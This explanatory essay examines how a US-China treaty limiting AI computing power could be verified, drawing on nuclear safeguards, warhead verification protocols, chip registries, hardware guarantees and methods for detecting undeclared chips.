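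New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead limits for another year. In Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

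### Nuclear material by weight and by item

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material from civilian use. Its methods differ between plants that handle loose material and places that hold separate objects.

Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium handle gas, liquid and powder, which inspectors can only measure. They calculate a balance:

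unaccounted for = starting stock + received − shipped − ending stock

Because of measurement errors, the answer is almost never exactly zero, so the agency checks whether it is larger than those errors would explain. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the books could be off by ten bombs' worth in a year even if no plutonium was diverted. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and resident inspectors at large plants.

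Fuel at a power reactor comes in assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count and check. They then seal the container so that they don't have to count again. The agency's traditional metal seal has random scratches inside its cap, which the agency photographs before use and checks against the photographs when the seal comes back. Matching scratches and an unbroken wire show that nobody has opened the container since the last visit.

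Under nuclear safeguards, a state sends its detailed accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps them confidential and tells other governments its conclusions. The identities of fuel assemblies go to this neutral body, whereas under New START the United States and Russia gave missile codes directly to each other.

AI chips are separate objects, so they suit the second method better. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear accounting but notes that chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't detect them. Seals could be useful for chips in storage, which can't send signed replies. If inspectors counted 500 boxed chips and sealed the room, they could check one seal the next year instead of reading 500 serial numbers.

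### Proving that a hidden object is a warhead

A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would need inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement was a real warhead. But the host can't let them see how it is built. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a way to do this in *Nature*:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, perhaps one that the inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile, and guard it jointly.
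2. The host prepares panels of neutron detectors and secretly loads each spot with a starting count. If a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a spot and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads 700.
3. The inspectors choose at random which panel goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The host fires neutrons through both.
5. If both are real, every spot on both panels reads about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake leaves some spots too high or too low.

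The host can't load a panel to match a fake, because it doesn't know where the inspectors will put the panel. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of getting away with cheating in one round and about a 3% chance over five rounds. The original paper tested the idea with simulations, and a 2016 experiment tested it on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

This method is a property proof, so the host could present the same warhead twice. Inspectors would have to tag each object and watch it until the host dismantled it. They would also need to know where the reference came from and that nobody had swapped it. So the method keeps the design hidden but still requires identifying a few objects and containers.

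The secret information about an AI chip is mostly what it is computing. Nvidia publishes the H100's specifications, and a chip can prove which model of chip it is with a signature. Proving a property of a computation without revealing its contents would therefore matter more for a limit on training runs than for a limit on the number of chips.

### What the AI proposals ask for

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export advanced chips only to states whose AI safeguards an international agency had found adequate. Every such chip would have a unique ID, and a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. But the agency's expected members are US allies without China, at least at first, so the agreement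 would be closer to a shared export control than to a deal between rivals.

Aarne and Petrie deal more directly with states that distrust each other. They propose security processors that they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They would register chips with and without these processors, data centers, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment, with random inspections of each.

The treaty's parties also have to trust the processors. A signature from an Nvidia chip is weak evidence to China about an American data center, since the US government could order Nvidia to certify false keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest a jointly reviewed design, or two processors in each device, one from each bloc, that have to agree. Inspectors would watch the factories, and customers would receive random devices so that nobody could send a rigged batch to a particular buyer. An international body would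 also test about one finished device in 1,000 and image some of them in detail. If someone had rigged 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

Ansari thinks the standard should be evidence of tampering, not perfect protection. A state could take chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. A back door added at the factory is the bigger risk because it would affect a whole production run. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough.

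*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes isolated computers that would avoid that wait, but both sides would have to trust the computers and their guards.

### A ceiling, a training ban and a transfer ban

Whether anonymous evidence is enough depends on what the states have promised.

| Promise | What anonymous evidence can show | Where identity matters | What remains open |
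|---|---|---|---|
| At most 160 billion TPP | The declared total, and whether a chip at a declared site was in it | A code that lasts for the reporting period is enough | Chips at undeclared sites |
| No training run above 10^26 operations | What a sampled chip computed, if it keeps reliable logs | The model matters more than the chip | Runs on undeclared or older chips |
| No chips to certain third states | Which state a chip was sold to | Finding the person who moved it | Resales that no one recorded |

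To show that it was within the ceiling, China could run the counting protocol for its own chips and publish only the total. Inspectors could then check running chips against the count, as they could for a cap on one company. A chip whose code was missing would be undeclared, like a missile without a listed code.

A treaty that limits computing power would have to define which chips count toward each country's limit. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, China gains computing power, but the number of chips on Chinese territory doesn't change. If the treaty counted chips by location, each side could evade its limit by moving chips abroad. If it counted them by who uses them, the parties would need customer records from Malaysian operators, who wouldn't be bound by the treaty.

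Enforcing a ban on large training runs requires evidence about what the chips computed. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip's firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model and records a hash of it. Inspectors would sample some chips, compare their logs with the training runs the developer declared, and recompute parts of those runs on a computer that both sides trusted.

For a treaty limiting AI computing, the identity of the model matters most. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, could be disguised as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. Logs from individual chips wouldn't reveal this if each run looked complete. Inspectors would have to notice that one run started from the model that another had produced, and matching hashes of the two models would show this. They would also need a way to find the same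 chip again, but a temporary code would be enough.

Less demanding checks provide weaker evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* mentions sending challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. But the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, and chips answering customers' questions are also in use, so most alarms would probably be false.

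The states could also limit how many chips work together. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the links between chips so that a group can prove its size and membership. The chips would have to recognize each other, but outsiders wouldn't need to identify them. Training over ordinary internet connections weakens this limit. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are still far from the frontier, and it is unclear how close the method will get.

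A ban on transfers to third states seems to need chip identity the most, but the evidence only has to point to a state, because states are the responsible parties under a treaty. If inspectors found H100s in a country that neither side may supply, each side would blame the other, and only a sale list could settle the dispute. Each chip could prove that it was on the list of chips sold to buyers in China, without revealing which buyer or which chip. China could then use its own records to find the company that let them leave the country.

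Attributing chips to the country on their label would be unfair if they had changed hands legally since the first sale. If a Chinese company had resold them to a firm in Indonesia, which then shipped them elsewhere, the label would still list China. The states would therefore need to record transfers between countries, but not every sale within a country.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of this evidence comes from chips that a state has declared. If China declared 8 million H100s and hid another million, inspectors could verify the identity, location and workload of every declared chip and still not detect the hidden ones.

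From its first day, a treaty would have trouble accounting for the chips that already exist. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and expect it to cover nearly everything, since a few large companies own most data center chips. They concede that nobody could prove that no secret government data center existed, and that governments might pressure companies to falsify records. If Grunewald and Fist's central estimate is right, 140,000 chips were also smuggled into China in 2024 alone, enough for four runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The Chinese government may not know where all of them are, so its first declaration could be wrong even if it didn't intend to cheat.

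Factory records allow a check on the whole system:

chips made = declared by both sides + sold to other states + destroyed + unexplained

The IAEA uses the same kind of balance for loose material, and it has the same weakness here. If factories had made 20 million chips and the records were accurate to 1%, 200,000 chips could be unaccounted for in a year even if no one had cheated. That is enough for six of the training runs described above. Identifying each chip at the factory would remove most of the error, because every chip would have to appear on someone's list.

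Inspectors can only notice that a chip is missing if it was registered, and a factory could register fewer chips than it makes by overstating its defect rate. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one silicon wafer, so 200,000 wafers hold about 12 million. If 80% of them work, the factory has 9.6 million good chips. If it claims that only 75% work, it can register 9 million and hide 600,000.

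Other suppliers' records could expose undeclared chips. Each H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a handful of companies make. The 9 million declared chips would use 45 million stacks, but the factory would have had to buy 48 million. Defects in the silicon could not explain the extra 3 million, although packaging failures would account for some. This check uses only totals, which come from companies with no obvious reason to coordinate a lie, unless one government controls them all.

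That exception is important because China is building its own chip industry. Ansari counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide, as of 2023, that could make more advanced chips, most of them in countries friendly to the United States. A Chinese factory using Chinese memory would leave few records abroad, so inspectors would have to stand at its gate. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, US inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. They counted what came out and could measure or scan objects large enough to hold a banned missile. Chips are much harder to monitor this way, since a car could carry hundreds of them.

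Serial numbers can give away production figures even without inspectors. During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942 they estimated 327 tanks, against 342 in German records found later, while conventional intelligence had put the figure at 1,550. If numbering starts at 1 and the highest of k captured numbers is m, the estimate of the total is:

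m + m/k − 1

If the highest serial number among nine seized chips were 900,000, the estimate of total production would be about 1 million, give or take 100,000. A factory can defeat this method by numbering its chips at random, but it would have more trouble explaining even one working chip whose key doesn't appear in any declaration.

North Korea's case shows how one physical sample can contradict a country's records. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the agency's chemical analysis suggested several. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing, and the agency couldn't use it to force North Korea to open the sites.

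Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centers. Aarne and Petrie expect them to study satellite images, watch for factories converted into data centers, and notice when AI researchers change their behavior. The 32,000 H100s in the example would draw about 22 megawatts for the chips alone, and most of that leaves the building as heat. Ansari says infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers, but finds no published error rates for spotting AI training from power use. A state could also make the heat and power use harder to detect by putting the chips beside a steel mill.

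### Why states might refuse

Better evidence can't help if neither side wants a limit. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Beijing therefore insists that the other two make large cuts before it accepts any limit. It could make the same demand about chips, where the United States leads. An equal ceiling would probably bind the Americans first, and a ceiling proportional to what each side already has would lock in their lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to The Straits Times.

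Chips become outdated quickly, which makes cheating less attractive than it was with plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones overtake them within years or even months. A secret site would need new deliveries to stay useful, and someone could notice each one. This helps enforce a ceiling on computing more than a ban on one dangerous training run, which a state might finish before its chips were out of date.

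The United States could also offer Nvidia chips in return, and China might accept inspectors to get them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if governments could reliably see what chips were doing, they would have less reason to keep them out of rival countries, though the confidence required might be extremely high. Without such a trade, export controls may make a later treaty harder to verify. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's chip industry. Unlike the chips China buys from TSMC's customers, chips made in Chinese factories leave no record in Taiwan.
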